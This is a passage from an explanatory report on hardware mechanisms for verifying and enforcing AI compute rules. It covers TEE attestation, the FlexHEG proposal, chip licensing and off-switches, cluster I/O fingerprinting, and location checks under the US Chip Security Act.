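Rezabek and colleagues combine two roots of trust. The processor attests to the enclave as usual, and a Trusted Platform Module certified by the cloud provider attests to the host machine. They check that both pieces of evidence describe the same machine, so an attacker can't pair a computer at home with a report from a cloud server. They built the system on Google's cloud with Intel processors. It doesn't yet work with AMD processors, which don't record measurements while the virtual machine is running. The approach resembles Apple's use of a second vendor on Google's servers,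 since a thief with Intel's key would still lack the cloud provider's.

TEE Anchor does not need the extra module. Every processor with an enclave has a unique identification number that appears in its attestation evidence. The organization that owns the machines signs a certificate for each number, and a user's software checks that the number in the attestation has a certificate from an organization the user trusts. A report forged with a key stolen from some other server carries that server's number and fails the check. The check took about 5 milliseconds on an Intel server, while Sakurai reports that the module in the Proof of Cloud design needs 300 to 550 milliseconds to produce its evidence. The organization can also cancel a compromised machine's certificate without waiting for the chipmaker.

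Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements let an owner sign a certificate for its own machines, much as in TEE Anchor, but only for Intel processors. AMD can give registered cloud providers, and apparently no one else, a signing key so that a report shows which provider's machine it came from.

The Proof of Cloud Alliance relies less on the owner's word. Several independent organizations jointly manage its public, append-only register of processors and their locations. Members may witness a machine's addition in person or use radio tags that show tampering, and a majority of members must approve each addition. This is slower and more expensive than signing a certificate, and it reintroduces the problems of seals and inspectors.

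With these methods, a stolen key is useful only if it comes from a machine on a particular list, rather than from any genuine machine in the world. This is a big improvement for a customer of a well-run data center, since an attacker now has to get into that building instead of buying a server. The key on any given machine is no harder to steal.

It does not cover the journey to the data center, however. Someone who was alone with a server in transit could copy its key and send the server on in working order. The new owner, unaware of the copying, would then certify the processor's number, and reports signed with the copied key would carry a number on the approved list. Sakurai puts such compromises outside TEE Anchor's scope and makes the organization responsible for its procurement, but suggests resetting the processor when it arrives so that any keys copied on the way become useless. A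 tamper-evident seal on the crate would also help, because the attestation would not reveal that somebody had opened the machine.

The location proofs also assume that the data center's owner can be trusted. Rezabek and colleagues treat the data center as a neutral third party whose reputation is worth more to it than anything it could steal. This is plausible when Google rents servers to a bank, but not when a company has bought accelerators through a shell firm, or when a government runs its own data center and wants to hide what it is training. These owners would willingly certify their own machines, so a regulator who wanted to rely on attestation from such a site would need either inspectors there to keep an independent register of the machines, or accelerators whose keys are physically protected against their owners.

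## Hardware that could enforce AI rules: the FlexHEG proposal

Confidential Computing does not stop the owner of the building from attacking the hardware, and export regulators and treaty inspectors worry about that owner most. Researchers have therefore proposed hardware-enabled mechanisms, which are functions built into AI hardware that check whether its owner follows certain rules, or enforce them. For example, an accelerator might report how much computation a training run used, or stop working when its licence expires.

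The most ambitious proposal is FlexHEG (Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees). David Dalrymple ("davidad") developed the original concept and co-wrote *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), the first of three reports on it for ARIA, a British government research funder. Rival governments might accept limits on their AI development if they could check that the others were complying, but thorough checks would reveal how each side's models work, and no inspector exists whom all the major powers would trust with that knowledge. Under FlexHEG, hardware attached to each accelerator would do the checking instead.

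### A processor beside the accelerator

The hardware has two parts. The *guarantee processor* is a small general-purpose chip that sits between the accelerator and the outside world and can read the data and instructions going in and out. The *secure enclosure* is a physical casing around both chips and the accelerator's memory.

The guarantee processor checks what the accelerator does and signs statements about it. These statements can be narrow enough for a developer to prove that training a model took fewer than a certain number of operations without revealing the exact number, the data or the model's design. The processor also encrypts whatever leaves the casing so that only approved devices can read it. A company could then let a foreign customer run a model while preventing them from copying it or removing its safeguards.

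FlexHEG is "flexible" because its rules can change. In the second report, Petrie and Aarne describe a guarantee processor that accepts an update only if enough of the authorised parties have signed it, for example five of seven governments. An owner could avoid a new rule by not installing the update, so Petrie and colleagues suggest that the processor could block an accelerator that has not been updated for, say, three months.

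Petrie and Aarne work through one rule in detail, a limit on the number of operations used to train a model. The main difficulty is double counting. Suppose accelerator A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to accelerator B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. If each device kept a single running total, B would report 3,000, and A would add this to its own 2,000 and get 5,000. The two have performed only 3,000 between them. Each guarantee processor therefore keeps a list with a separate count for every accelerator that contributed to its data:

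1. At the start, the operator turns every accelerator off and on again to clear its memory, and each guarantee processor sets its own count to zero.
2. Whenever an accelerator sends data, its guarantee processor attaches its whole list.
3. The receiving processor compares the two lists and keeps the higher count for each accelerator.
4. The total for any result is the sum of the counts on the list.

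In the example, A ends up with 2,000 for itself and 1,000 for B, which gives the right total. Each entry needs about 28 bytes, so a list of a million accelerators takes up about 30 megabytes, much less than the gigabytes that accelerators exchange during training.

A developer could still try to split a large run into several small ones by taking the partly trained model out of the system and bringing it back as if it were new training data. Petrie and Aarne suggest admitting outside data only if an auditor has inspected it or can confirm that it existed some time ago. With a limit of 10^26 operations per run and a three-month delay, a developer would need more than two years to reach 10^27 operations this way.

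The hardware could not enforce rules that depend on what people intend. Petrie and colleagues give the example of a model that looks for weaknesses in a computer system. The computation is the same whether the user wants to repair the weaknesses or exploit them.

### Records of the past, promises about the future

Petrie and Aarne's central distinction is between verifying what an accelerator has done and limiting what it will do. Tamper evidence is enough for verification. A government that wants to know whether a rival has trained a forbidden model needs a reliable record. If the rival opens the casings to falsify the record, inspectors can find the damage, so large-scale cheating would show up either in the record or on the casings.

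A promise about the future is harder to enforce. If a government agrees never to exceed a limit and later decides to break the agreement openly, it will not care whether it leaves traces of tampering, and finding them will not stop the training run. The accelerator therefore has to disable itself before its owner can remove the checks.

Erasing the keys, as IBM's cards do, may not stop an accelerator from running. Petrie and Aarne therefore want tampering to cause permanent damage, and list three ways to do it. Capacitors could send a destructive voltage through the chip, and this would be possible on existing designs. Antifuses, tiny links that a device can connect but never disconnect, could be spread through a chip designed to work only while they are in a certain state. The most experimental idea is a reactive material on the chip's surface that would burn out important parts.

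If the hardware disabled itself when it detected tampering, a false alarm would destroy the accelerator. Even an operator that intended to follow the rules would therefore have good reason to accept tamper evidence but oppose disablement.

### Four settings, four adversaries

How strong the casing has to be depends on who might attack it. Petrie and Aarne consider four settings.

| Setting | Who might attack | What the attacker wants | Protection needed |
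|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic regulation | An AI company | To cheat without detection | Tamper evidence and random inspections |
| Checking a treaty | A government | To cheat without detection | Tamper evidence, inspections and intelligence work |
| Enforcing a treaty | A government that may break it openly | To use the accelerators without limits | Disablement before the checks come off |
| Protecting a model | Thieves or dishonest employees | To copy the model or other secrets | Erasure of the secrets, and a warning to the owner |

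A company cheating its regulator has to keep the number of people involved small, because any of them might report it. Even so, dozens of Volkswagen employees helped the company cheat on emissions tests. A company could also tamper with a few accelerators and report them as lost, so a regulator would have to track how many go missing.

A government could put hundreds of specialists to work in secret. It might also have helped design the hardware, since rival governments would each want a say, and could have introduced a subtle weakness to exploit later. Petrie and Aarne think such weaknesses would be very hard to rule out.

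A government that openly breaks a treaty could assign thousands of experts to the attack without hiding them, but it would need to unlock a great many accelerators. A thief may need only one, which makes the task easier in this respect, so the casing has to erase its secrets immediately. The owner also has to learn about the attack so that nobody keeps using the compromised device. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each accelerator send a frequent "all OK" message, and that someone investigate when the messages stop.

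### From one chip to a whole building

The casing could surround a chip, a circuit board, a tray, a rack or an entire data center. Petrie and Aarne note that a casing around the chip can be installed early, so it would protect the accelerator through most of the supply chain. Getting past it would probably require specialised laboratory equipment.

A casing around a tray or rack would be quicker to develop, because it could have standard dimensions and hold any accelerator of the right size. But an intruder who got through it would reach every accelerator inside, and there would be more wall to defend. A large casing also has to cope with more failures. Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s was interrupted 466 times in 54 days, about nine times a day, and Meta attributed most of the unexpected interruptions to hardware. Many of the 466 may not have required anyone to open a machine,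 but a sealed rack would have to handle them all.

The choice of boundary also affects how much data needs encrypting, because an intruder outside could read or change anything that crosses it. Petrie and Aarne estimated that if an H100 did the encryption itself, encrypting the traffic to its memory would take about 11 percent of its computing power, the fast links to other GPUs about 3 percent, and the slower connection to the wider network about 0.5 percent. A boundary that includes the memory avoids the need to encrypt memory traffic, and one around a group of linked GPUs avoids most of the encryption on the fast links.

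These are rough estimates, and dedicated circuits could do the work with less overhead. But if FlexHEG slowed training by 10 to 13 percent, as Confidential Computing does on Blackwell, it would be expensive for the companies that train the largest models.

When the casing is a whole building, it consists of walls, guards and cameras. This is the quickest option to set up because data centers already have all three. It does not protect an accelerator in transit, and the guards would have to answer to someone other than the owner.

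### How to add it, and how long it would take

Petrie and Aarne compare four ways of adding the checks.

| Version | Advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated into the chip or board | Best security and access to data | Needs the maker's help and years of design work; can't go on existing accelerators |
| Retrofitted as a separate part | Other companies could make it | Easier for an attacker to disconnect |
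| New firmware | Fast, and uses processors already on the accelerator | Relies on the device's existing physical protection |
| Software in a secure enclave | Fastest | Can document use, but the owner can run other software instead |

For the integrated version, they estimate that makers would need one to four years to add the changes to all leading designs, and that older chips would then remain useful for the most advanced AI work for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. The new accelerators would therefore displace the old ones 3.7 to 7.9 years after work begins. If the makers started in December 2026, that would be between the second half of 2030 and late 2034. Petrie and Aarne's own goal was to be ready for large-scale deployment by 2027.

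A retrofitted version could be ready sooner. In the FlexHEG proposal, the preferred place for it is the network card, which connects a server to the rest of the data center. The guarantee processor could monitor traffic there without relying on details of the accelerator's internal design, and buyers can already replace the card with another company's. But the processor could monitor only what crosses the network, so it could miss work done entirely within one server unless it could also read the accelerator's memory. Large cloud companies would also have to replace networking equipment that they designed themselves.

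The reports do not give a price for the hardware, but Petrie and Aarne's "rough guess" is that buyers would tolerate a cost increase of 1 to 2 percent in typical circumstances, 5 percent if regulations required it, and 20 percent if leaders strongly supported it. On a $35,000 accelerator, these increases would be $350 to $700, $1,750 and $7,000. If the slowdown on Blackwell were also counted as a cost increase, it alone would exceed the 5 percent.

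The only prototype that Petrie and Aarne describe measures an accelerator's power use from outside at high resolution. Power use is a useful check on other records because it is difficult to falsify without altering the hardware. The prototype tests the measurement, but not the casing or the enforcement. Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026) rated twenty proposed mechanisms and put FlexHEG in the group that still "requires R&D", defined as technically plausible but without a working prototype.

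Petrie and Aarne proposed a development project costing between $10 million and $100 million. Their estimates for its parts total roughly 40 to 90 person-years, not counting the work to integrate them. Nearly half of the lower figure is for a language in which accelerators can describe their own computations and a system to check those descriptions. The first casing would only have to reveal tampering. They gave tamper resistance a lower priority, partly because they expected companies to develop it anyway to protect their models. They also suggested that governments with classified knowledge might be better placed to judge casings that could withstand a hostile state.

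So the project would deliver the half of FlexHEG that records past activity and leave most of the enforcement for later. This fits their view that governments can probably defeat today's best casings. They think an imperfect casing is good enough if an attack costs more than it gains, but that argument depends on the cost per accelerator, which they could not estimate.

### Licences: the CNAS and RAND proposals

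CNAS had proposed a more gradual approach in January 2024. CNAS noted that leading chips already have much of what is needed, such as secure boot and attestation, and recommended building on these features in three steps.

The first stage would be a firmware update for accelerators going to places with a high risk of diversion. Each accelerator would need an operating licence that the maker or a regulator renewed periodically, and withholding the renewal would disable a smuggled chip. The second stage would be tamper-evident hardware, and later generations would move toward "tamper-proofing". The design centers on a hardened security module on every high-end data center chip, which would stop the chip from working if its firmware was out of date or its licence had expired.

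Each step of this plan is useful even if the next one never happens. However, the first step would have the weakest physical protection and would be used where owners are most likely to attack it. Firmware alone should stop a smuggler who wants to resell the chip quickly, but a government laboratory would have much more time and skill to attack it.

RAND, an American research organisation, also published a report on hardware-enabled mechanisms in January 2024. In its "Offline Licensing" scheme, as Ansari describes it, an accelerator would drop to 1 percent of its normal performance when its licence expired. RAND compared this to an existing Intel product that lets customers pay to unlock processor features. A second scheme, "Fixed Set", would let an accelerator exchange data at high speed only with a chosen group of other accelerators, so that nobody could combine many small purchases into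 one large cluster. Ansari rates such limits as speculative when built into the chip. They may also become less useful as methods for training over ordinary internet connections improve. Start-ups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters this way.

RAND was cautious about physical security, and said that keeping such mechanisms secure in an adversary's hands needed more research.

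CNAS estimated that development would take leading chip firms 18 months to four years, and expected another four years to pass before enough of the chips were in use. Ansari adds the two periods to get five and a half to eight years. This is close to Petrie and Aarne's range, but the agreement is weak confirmation because Aarne also worked on the CNAS estimate.

### Ten thousand small off-switches

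A single security module gives an attacker one target. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes spreading enforcement throughout the chip instead. Thousands of tiny circuits, called security blocks, would each control a small but essential operation, such as adding numbers or routing data.

Each block works like a dead man's switch, which stops a machine unless somebody keeps holding it:

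1. When the chip turns on, every block has an allowance of zero and blocks its operation.
2. The block produces a random number, which the owner passes on to the licensing authority.
3. The authority signs a licence for that number with its private key.
4. The block checks the signature with a public key fixed in its circuits, and increases its allowance.
5. Every operation uses up a little of the allowance. When it reaches zero, the block stops, and the chip's results become faulty.

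The random number keeps the owner from reusing an old licence. In this design, the private key stays with the authority, so the chip holds no secret worth stealing.

According to Petrie, a block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use fewer than 400 million, or under 0.5 percent of the 80 billion in an H100. To unlock the chip, an attacker would have to neutralise the blocks without damaging the operations they control. An attacker who succeeded with each block 99.9 percent of the time would have a 0.999^10,000 chance, or about 1 in 22,000, of succeeding with all 10,000.

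That calculation holds only if the attempts are independent. A flaw in the blocks' shared design could let an attacker defeat them all at once, so Petrie recommends putting several different designs in each chip, some of which don't use the same kind of cryptography.

Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors would be enough once designers added protection against the usual laboratory attacks. The objection seems to be about cost more than feasibility, because blocks five times as large would still take up only 2.5 percent of the chip. Timing is a harder problem, because the blocks have to be part of the chip's original design and so can't help with accelerators that companies have already bought or that are about to go into production. Ansari puts off-switches in the same "requires R&D" group as FlexHEG.

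Petrie's design is meant mainly to stop a secret project with about a billion dollars from unlocking at least 10,000 chips. He treats stopping a government that does so openly as a more ambitious goal. The design suits its main purpose because an attacker who wants computing power has to repeat the work on every chip. It would do much less to protect a model's weights, which someone could try to copy while the chip was running under a valid licence.

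### The case against relying on the chip

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues drew on earlier research and 18 expert interviews to examine six largely independent ways of checking AI development. One uses features inside the AI chips. They concluded that, "absent major effort", these on-chip checks would probably have unfixable design flaws that would let owners get around them.

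Their main reason is that the same chip has to do the AI work and check it. Chip makers compete on speed and release dates, so they often give security lower priority. Security researchers told them that hardware companies rarely ask leading outside laboratories to test their products. A flaw in the circuits usually can't be fixed after manufacture, as Intel's reply to TEE.fail showed. Baker and colleagues calculated that replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Rival governments would also have to trust a supply chain that one of them might control.

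Baker and colleagues qualify their doubts about on-chip checks with the words "absent major effort". They say that a major effort may be feasible over a longer period, and that existing features might turn out to be secure enough. They also acknowledge that only on-chip checks have direct access to the chip's code and data. Anyone who observes a chip from outside has to infer what it is doing.

FlexHEG partly avoids the criticism. Baker and colleagues class it as an off-chip method because the guarantee processor can be a separate chip, which can be small, slow and open to inspection without limiting the accelerator's performance. But they add that the strongest versions would need redesigned hardware next to the accelerator. Ansari also notes that, because one processor does all the enforcement, an attacker who defeats it has defeated the whole system.

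Ansari is more optimistic about casings because he thinks they don't have to be perfect. Against companies and well-funded criminal or private groups, he argues, a mechanism only has to make cheating more expensive than compliance. A government could defeat the protection on a single chip, but he considers it economically implausible to do this thousands of times. He also thinks it is enough if such an attack leaves evidence, as in nuclear inspections. He worries more about a government altering the chips during manufacture, which could affect a whole production run.

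Petrie and Aarne are less sure that physical attacks can't be repeated at scale. They write that a government that found a weakness could set up a systematic process for disabling the checks. Who is right depends on the cost of each attack. If unlocking an accelerator cost $5,000, unlocking 10,000 of them would cost $50 million, a good price for $350 million of hardware. At $100,000 each, it would cost $1 billion, and only a government that couldn't buy chips any other way would consider it. Any estimate may also go out of date within a few years, as the fall in the price of attacking enclaves shows.

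This new hardware may not be necessary for some purposes. According to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), existing hardware can already protect a model's weights. It probably can against remote attackers, but the attacks on enclaves show that it can't yet protect them against an owner with physical access to the machine.

### Checking from outside the cluster

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes leaving the accelerators unchanged and monitoring the cables instead, using a gateway for all the data that enters and leaves a data center.

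1. The gateway computes a hash of the data passing through and sends only the hash to the inspecting side.
2. A passive optical splitter, which simply divides a beam of light, gives the owner a copy of everything the inspecting side receives. The owner can confirm that it contains nothing but hashes.
3. The owner stores the original data.
4. The inspecting side later picks hashes at random. The owner has to submit the matching data to a closed facility, which checks whether the declared work explains it without showing it to the inspectors.

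If one record in a thousand is false, checking 3,200 at random has a 96 percent chance of finding at least one, by the same arithmetic as for inspecting seals. The gateway also overwrites unused parts of each message and evens out the timing of messages, because an owner could otherwise hide information in either.

In the system Cankaya and colleagues describe, each side checks the other's equipment with its own. The advantage over FlexHEG is that the two sides never have to trust the same chip. The paper cites a 2026 survey that found that no single technique can assure a buyer that a capable adversary did not alter a chip during design or manufacture. Cankaya and colleagues expect a small team of engineers to be able to build a demonstration device in a few months, although a device that works for one link would still be far from a system for a data center with 100,000 accelerators.

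The gateway is meant to prevent the results of a secret training run from leaving the building through the cables. It can't stop the run itself, and somebody also has to make sure nobody carries the results out on a disk or connects a hidden transmitter.

Cankaya accepts this need for guards in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He doubts that anyone will soon, "if ever", be able to guarantee that a casing shows every attack by a highly capable adversary. His system would rely mainly on cameras, sensors or guards from several countries, with seals and casings as an extra layer. He wants such a system to be deployable within weeks or months and to cost less than 10 percent as much as the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1 percent.

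He argues that a government trying to hide its cheating has a harder task than one attacking openly, because it must escape detection every time. But he acknowledges that a cheat can practise in private on a copy of the monitoring equipment. He also notes that a hash mismatch may be caused by cheating, a broken component or an error in the checking software, so the two sides need an agreed way of finding out which.

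Outside monitoring can therefore replace FlexHEG's tamper evidence, but not its ability to disable accelerators that have been tampered with. If a government expelled the guards and unplugged the gateway, everyone else would know at once, as they did when Iran removed the IAEA's seals, but its accelerators would work as well as before.

### Backdoors and abuse

A mechanism that can disable an accelerator is dangerous if the wrong person controls it, as Nvidia argued in the H20 dispute. Petrie and Aarne also recognise that a government could use a weakness in FlexHEG to sabotage a rival's accelerators, either by shutting them down or by introducing small errors that slow its research, as the Stuxnet software did to Iranian nuclear equipment.

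CNAS replies that on-chip governance does not need secret monitoring or "insecure 'back doors'". Owners would know about the licences, and would make verifiable claims about their work without handing over the underlying data. This answers the charge of secrecy, but a foreign government that can refuse to renew a licence still has control over the chip. A buyer in China would probably care more about that control than about secrecy.

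Petrie and colleagues propose several safeguards. The design would be open, so anyone could look for backdoors. The parts that detect tampering and destroy the chip would be separate from the guarantee processor, so nobody could trigger them remotely. Several rival governments would have to approve any rule change, which should keep any one of them from using the system for its own purposes. Governments could also leave out enforcement, in which case FlexHEG would only produce evidence.

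Even if a design is open, the factory may not have followed it. The third report, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), proposes that inspectors thoroughly test about one in a thousand finished devices, with detailed imaging of at least some of them. If a factory had altered 1,000 devices, inspectors would have a 63 percent chance (1 − 0.999^1,000) of testing at least one. With 100 altered devices, the chance would be only about 10 percent. The report also proposes cameras in the factory, independent testing, and random allocation of devices to customers, so that a saboteur could not choose who received the altered ones.

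For governments that can't agree on one design, the FlexHEG proposal suggests using two guarantee processors, one made by each side, and shutting the accelerator down if their outputs differ. Neither side could then secretly approve a forbidden workload, but either could sabotage the accelerator by making its own processor give a wrong answer. The proposal also suggests that each side build the casings for the other side's accelerators, since it has a strong incentive to make them hard to open. This wouldn't work for the guarantee processor, because a hidden flaw in the licensing could let its maker restrict the other side's chips.

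Embedded off-switches have a similar problem with their licensing keys. Anyone who stole the keys could unlock every chip they cover, and if somebody destroyed every copy, those chips would stop for good. Petrie recommends keeping backups in several countries and requiring several parties to cooperate to issue a licence. He also suggests making each licence valid for days, so that a network failure doesn't immediately stop a data center.

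Ansari thinks the main objection to remote disablement is political, because it would give a few chip-producing countries, above all the United States, power over everyone else's computing. The IAEA, by comparison, cannot switch off a member state's reactor. Requiring consent from several governments would spread that power, but he found no detailed design for doing so. Baker and colleagues describe a milder arrangement, in which a country issues its own licences on a few known chips and the other side monitors those chips. The other side would know about every licence but could not refuse any.

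Dalrymple's original vision went much further in protecting owners' privacy. The accelerator would enforce the agreed rules entirely by itself, and no authority would need to know who owned it, where it was or what it was doing. Petrie and colleagues concluded that this was probably infeasible, at least at first, because some rules need human judgment and nobody could justify relying completely on a casing that had never been in wide use. Inspectors would therefore have to visit, which would require a register of each accelerator's owner and location.

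## Checking where chips are: the Chip Security Act

US officials have no register of where exported accelerators are or who owns them. The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would let the Commerce Department keep one. It would also require a way to check that AI chips sold abroad have not gone to China or another forbidden destination. The checks would use existing technology and produce evidence of diversion, but they would not disable a diverted chip, whereas FlexHEG might.

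### From a House bill to the defense bill

Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the bill in the House on May 15, 2025, with Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, and six other members of both parties (U.S. House of Representatives, *Chip Security Act*, 2025). Senator Tom Cotton leads a companion bill in the Senate, according to FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the legislation. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended text 42–0 on March 26, 2026 (The Lobby News, *Chip Security Act*).

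Few bills pass on their own, so the sponsors tried to attach this one to the National Defense Authorization Act, the defense bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Huizenga had drafted such an amendment in 2025 (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8*, 2025), and he offered a new one in June 2026. The House passed its defense bill on July 22 (Ripon Advance, *LaHood’s priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA*, 2026). By then lawmakers were working to include three export control measures aimed at China, and Beijing had called them a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026).

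The last obstacle to the Chip Security Act and two other measures seems to have gone on December 3, 2026, when Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled his support for the first time (Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026)). Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reported that House and Senate leaders had already agreed and that only Scott's approval was missing. The other two measures are the AI Overwatch Act, which would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the MATCH Act, which covers chipmaking machines.

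Scott's committee questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, the same day. Huang said he believed that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

The Chip Security Act was close to becoming law at the start of December, but Congress had not released the final text of the defense bill by December 4. The most recent published version is Huizenga's June amendment, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), and negotiators may have changed some of the provisions described below.

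### What would count as a check

The bill calls a check a "chip security mechanism", which can be an in-person inspection as well as a circuit. The June amendment names three kinds and allows others.

| Check | Where the evidence comes from | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's site | Visitors | Replicas, or enough warning to prepare |
| Periodic statements by a US-based company, its subsidiary, or another entity that Commerce considers reliable | Whoever controls the chips | The company is mistaken or lying |
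| Location verification through a "trusted landmark server" | The chip's key and the server's clock | A copied key, or a chip that never replies |

Commerce could also accept any other method that shows "with significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip. The bill calls the statements in the second row "attestations", but they are declarations by people, unrelated to the signed measurements that a root of trust produces. A US-based company could make these declarations only if it kept continuous, secure control over how the chips were operated, repaired and thrown away.

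Commerce would decide which checks apply, and could choose different ones for different regions and buyers. The visit at which Super Micro's auditors allegedly counted replicas in Thailand would meet the definition of an on-site audit, so the warehouse would have passed under a rule that accepted any audit. But the amendment requires "reliable verification", so Commerce could insist that auditors turn the machines on.

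The checks would cover only chips and computers meant for data centers. Ordinary processors, network switch chips, and contract chip factories such as TSMC's are exempt. Chips inside the United States are also exempt, and someone who bought accelerators there and smuggled them out would already be breaking export rules and be unlikely to install a location check. This gap may be small in practice if Nvidia builds the check into the software for every chip, which would spare it the work of maintaining a separate version for American customers.

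The amendment does not direct Commerce to require kill switches, "geofencing" (which would stop a chip from working outside an approved area), or location checks that need physical changes to the hardware. It does not forbid Commerce from requiring them either, and another clause leaves the department's existing export powers unchanged.

### Deadlines and the duty to report

| Time after the bill becomes law | What Commerce would do | If that happened on December 31, 2026 |
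|---|---|---|
| 210 days | Report to Congress on the checks it plans | July 2027 |
| 270 days | Publish proposed rules | September 2027 |
| 1 year | Issue the final rule and require checks on exported chips | December 2027 |
| 2 years | Report on possible stronger checks, then again each year for three years | December 2028 |
| Up to 2 years after an assessment | Require the stronger checks, if it judges them appropriate | Late 2030, after the first assessment |

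The committee's March text required Commerce to mandate checks "to the maximum extent practicable". The June amendment requires them to the extent consistent with Commerce's own recommendations to Congress, so a cautious report in July could lead to a weak rule in December. Commerce could also waive the requirements if they burdened American competitiveness too much while foreign chips without such checks were plentiful, but it would have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a quantitative analysis.

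According to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, the Senate bill of May 2025 would have required exporters to report any credible evidence of diversion, tampering or unauthorized use. Under the June amendment, the final rule "may" include a reporting duty. If Commerce includes one, it could be broader than the original. Companies would have to report whenever a check fails to confirm that a chip is where it should be, once they have had reasonable time to investigate or to repair the check. Evidence of tampering, including attempts to disable or deceive the check, would count as such a failure.

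The difference matters because there is usually no direct sign that a chip has been smuggled. If a chip stopped replying, the seller could argue that it had no credible evidence of smuggling, but not that the check had confirmed the chip's location.

The bill addresses tamper resistance in its stronger checks. Commerce would have to study ways of preventing owners from tampering with chips and estimate what it would cost someone to defeat each one "at scale". Petrie and Aarne could not give such an estimate for FlexHEG's casings. Commerce's first estimate would be due two years after the bill became law.

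*H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), a cost estimate from the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), puts the direct cost to the government at only $12 million up to 2031, roughly the price of 43 restricted servers. The money would pay for ten more people at the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that enforces export controls. CBO also found that the bill's mandates would cost companies less than the legal threshold of $214 million a year. That finding leaves out the cost of building and running the checks, because conditions for obtaining an export licence don't legally count as mandates. It covers little more than the cost of answering the department's questions.

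### Measuring distance with a clock

A landmark server at a location the checker knows can determine a chip's maximum distance by sending it a random number and timing the signed reply. This adds timing to the key check that would have exposed the Thai replicas. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), compared several methods and found this one the most promising. GPS is far more precise but easier to fake.

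Light travels through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond. The signal has to go there and back, so a reply that takes *t* milliseconds can have come from at most 100 × *t* kilometers away.

Suppose a buyer says its accelerators are in Singapore, and a chip replies to a landmark server there in 5 milliseconds. The chip is then within 500 kilometers of the server. That circle includes Kuala Lumpur and part of Sumatra, but no part of China. Hong Kong is about 2,600 kilometers from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds, even over a straight cable.

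If the reply takes 30 milliseconds, the chip could be in Hong Kong, or it could be down the road on a slow network. Bends in the cables, equipment along the route and the time the chip needs to sign its reply all add delay, which makes the chip look farther away than it is. A fast reply is therefore good evidence that the chip is near the server, but a slow one shows very little about where it is. An honest owner with a poor connection might need a closer server.

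Radio signals travel through air about 50% faster than light travels through fiber, so a strict checker would allow 150 kilometers per millisecond of round-trip time. The round trip between Hong Kong and Singapore would then take at least about 17 milliseconds, still far more than 5.

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, puts the accuracy of location checks at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). Twenty miles corresponds to about a third of a millisecond of reply time. That is accurate enough to tell Singapore from Shenzhen, but not to show which warehouse a chip is in. Checks are also harder near borders. Hanoi is less than 200 kilometers from China, so a chip there would have to reply in under 2 milliseconds to show that it had not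 crossed the border, and the landmark server would have to be in or near the city.

Timing also makes it harder to relay an inspector's question to a genuine chip abroad, because the reply would arrive noticeably late if that chip was far enough away.

### The clock finds the key

If an owner copied the key out of a chip, an ordinary computer in Singapore could answer location checks quickly and with a valid signature while the chip itself ran in Shenzhen. Location verification shows where the key is, so it is evidence of where the chip is only if the chip's tamper resistance keeps anyone from extracting the key.

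IAPS found that a software-only location check would be feasible in the near future and relatively cheap. But the added software would not protect the key, so the check would be only as strong as the chip's existing physical protection.

Researchers have cheaply stolen attestation keys from Intel servers, which is a bad sign for location checks, although they did not take a key from an Nvidia GPU. Location checks would be somewhat less fragile than the system the researchers attacked, where one stolen key could be used to attest for any machine. A location check requires a particular chip's key, so a smuggler moving 10,000 accelerators would need 10,000 keys.

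A smuggler who can't copy the key can leave the chip disconnected. Accelerators also stop responding for innocent reasons, such as repairs, network faults, or storage. If 1 percent of a fleet of 100,000 chips were silent for innocent reasons at any time, investigators would have to separate 1,000 innocent cases from perhaps a few real diversions. The ten extra staff in CBO's estimate would also have to write the rules, process licences, look for unlicensed exporters and prepare reports for Congress. BIS's resources are already so limited that cracking down on smuggling has proved almost impossible, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

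A checker may be able to identify a GPU by its physical traits instead of a key. Research presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in 2026 did this, though so far only on a small scale. The approach is attractive because there is no secret to copy. It resembles the physically unclonable functions described earlier and has the same difficulty with heat and ageing.

Testing only a few chips is a serious limitation for this kind of work. Suppose a method mistakes one chip for another once in every 1,000 comparisons. A test on 20 chips involves 190 pairs, so it would probably show no mistakes. In a fleet of 100,000, each chip would resemble about 100 others, and one chip left behind could pass for some of the missing ones. Speed may also be a problem. If measuring the traits took even a second, the measurement could not also serve as the signed reply in a delay check,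 where every millisecond adds 100 kilometers to the chip's possible distance.

### CSET's assessment

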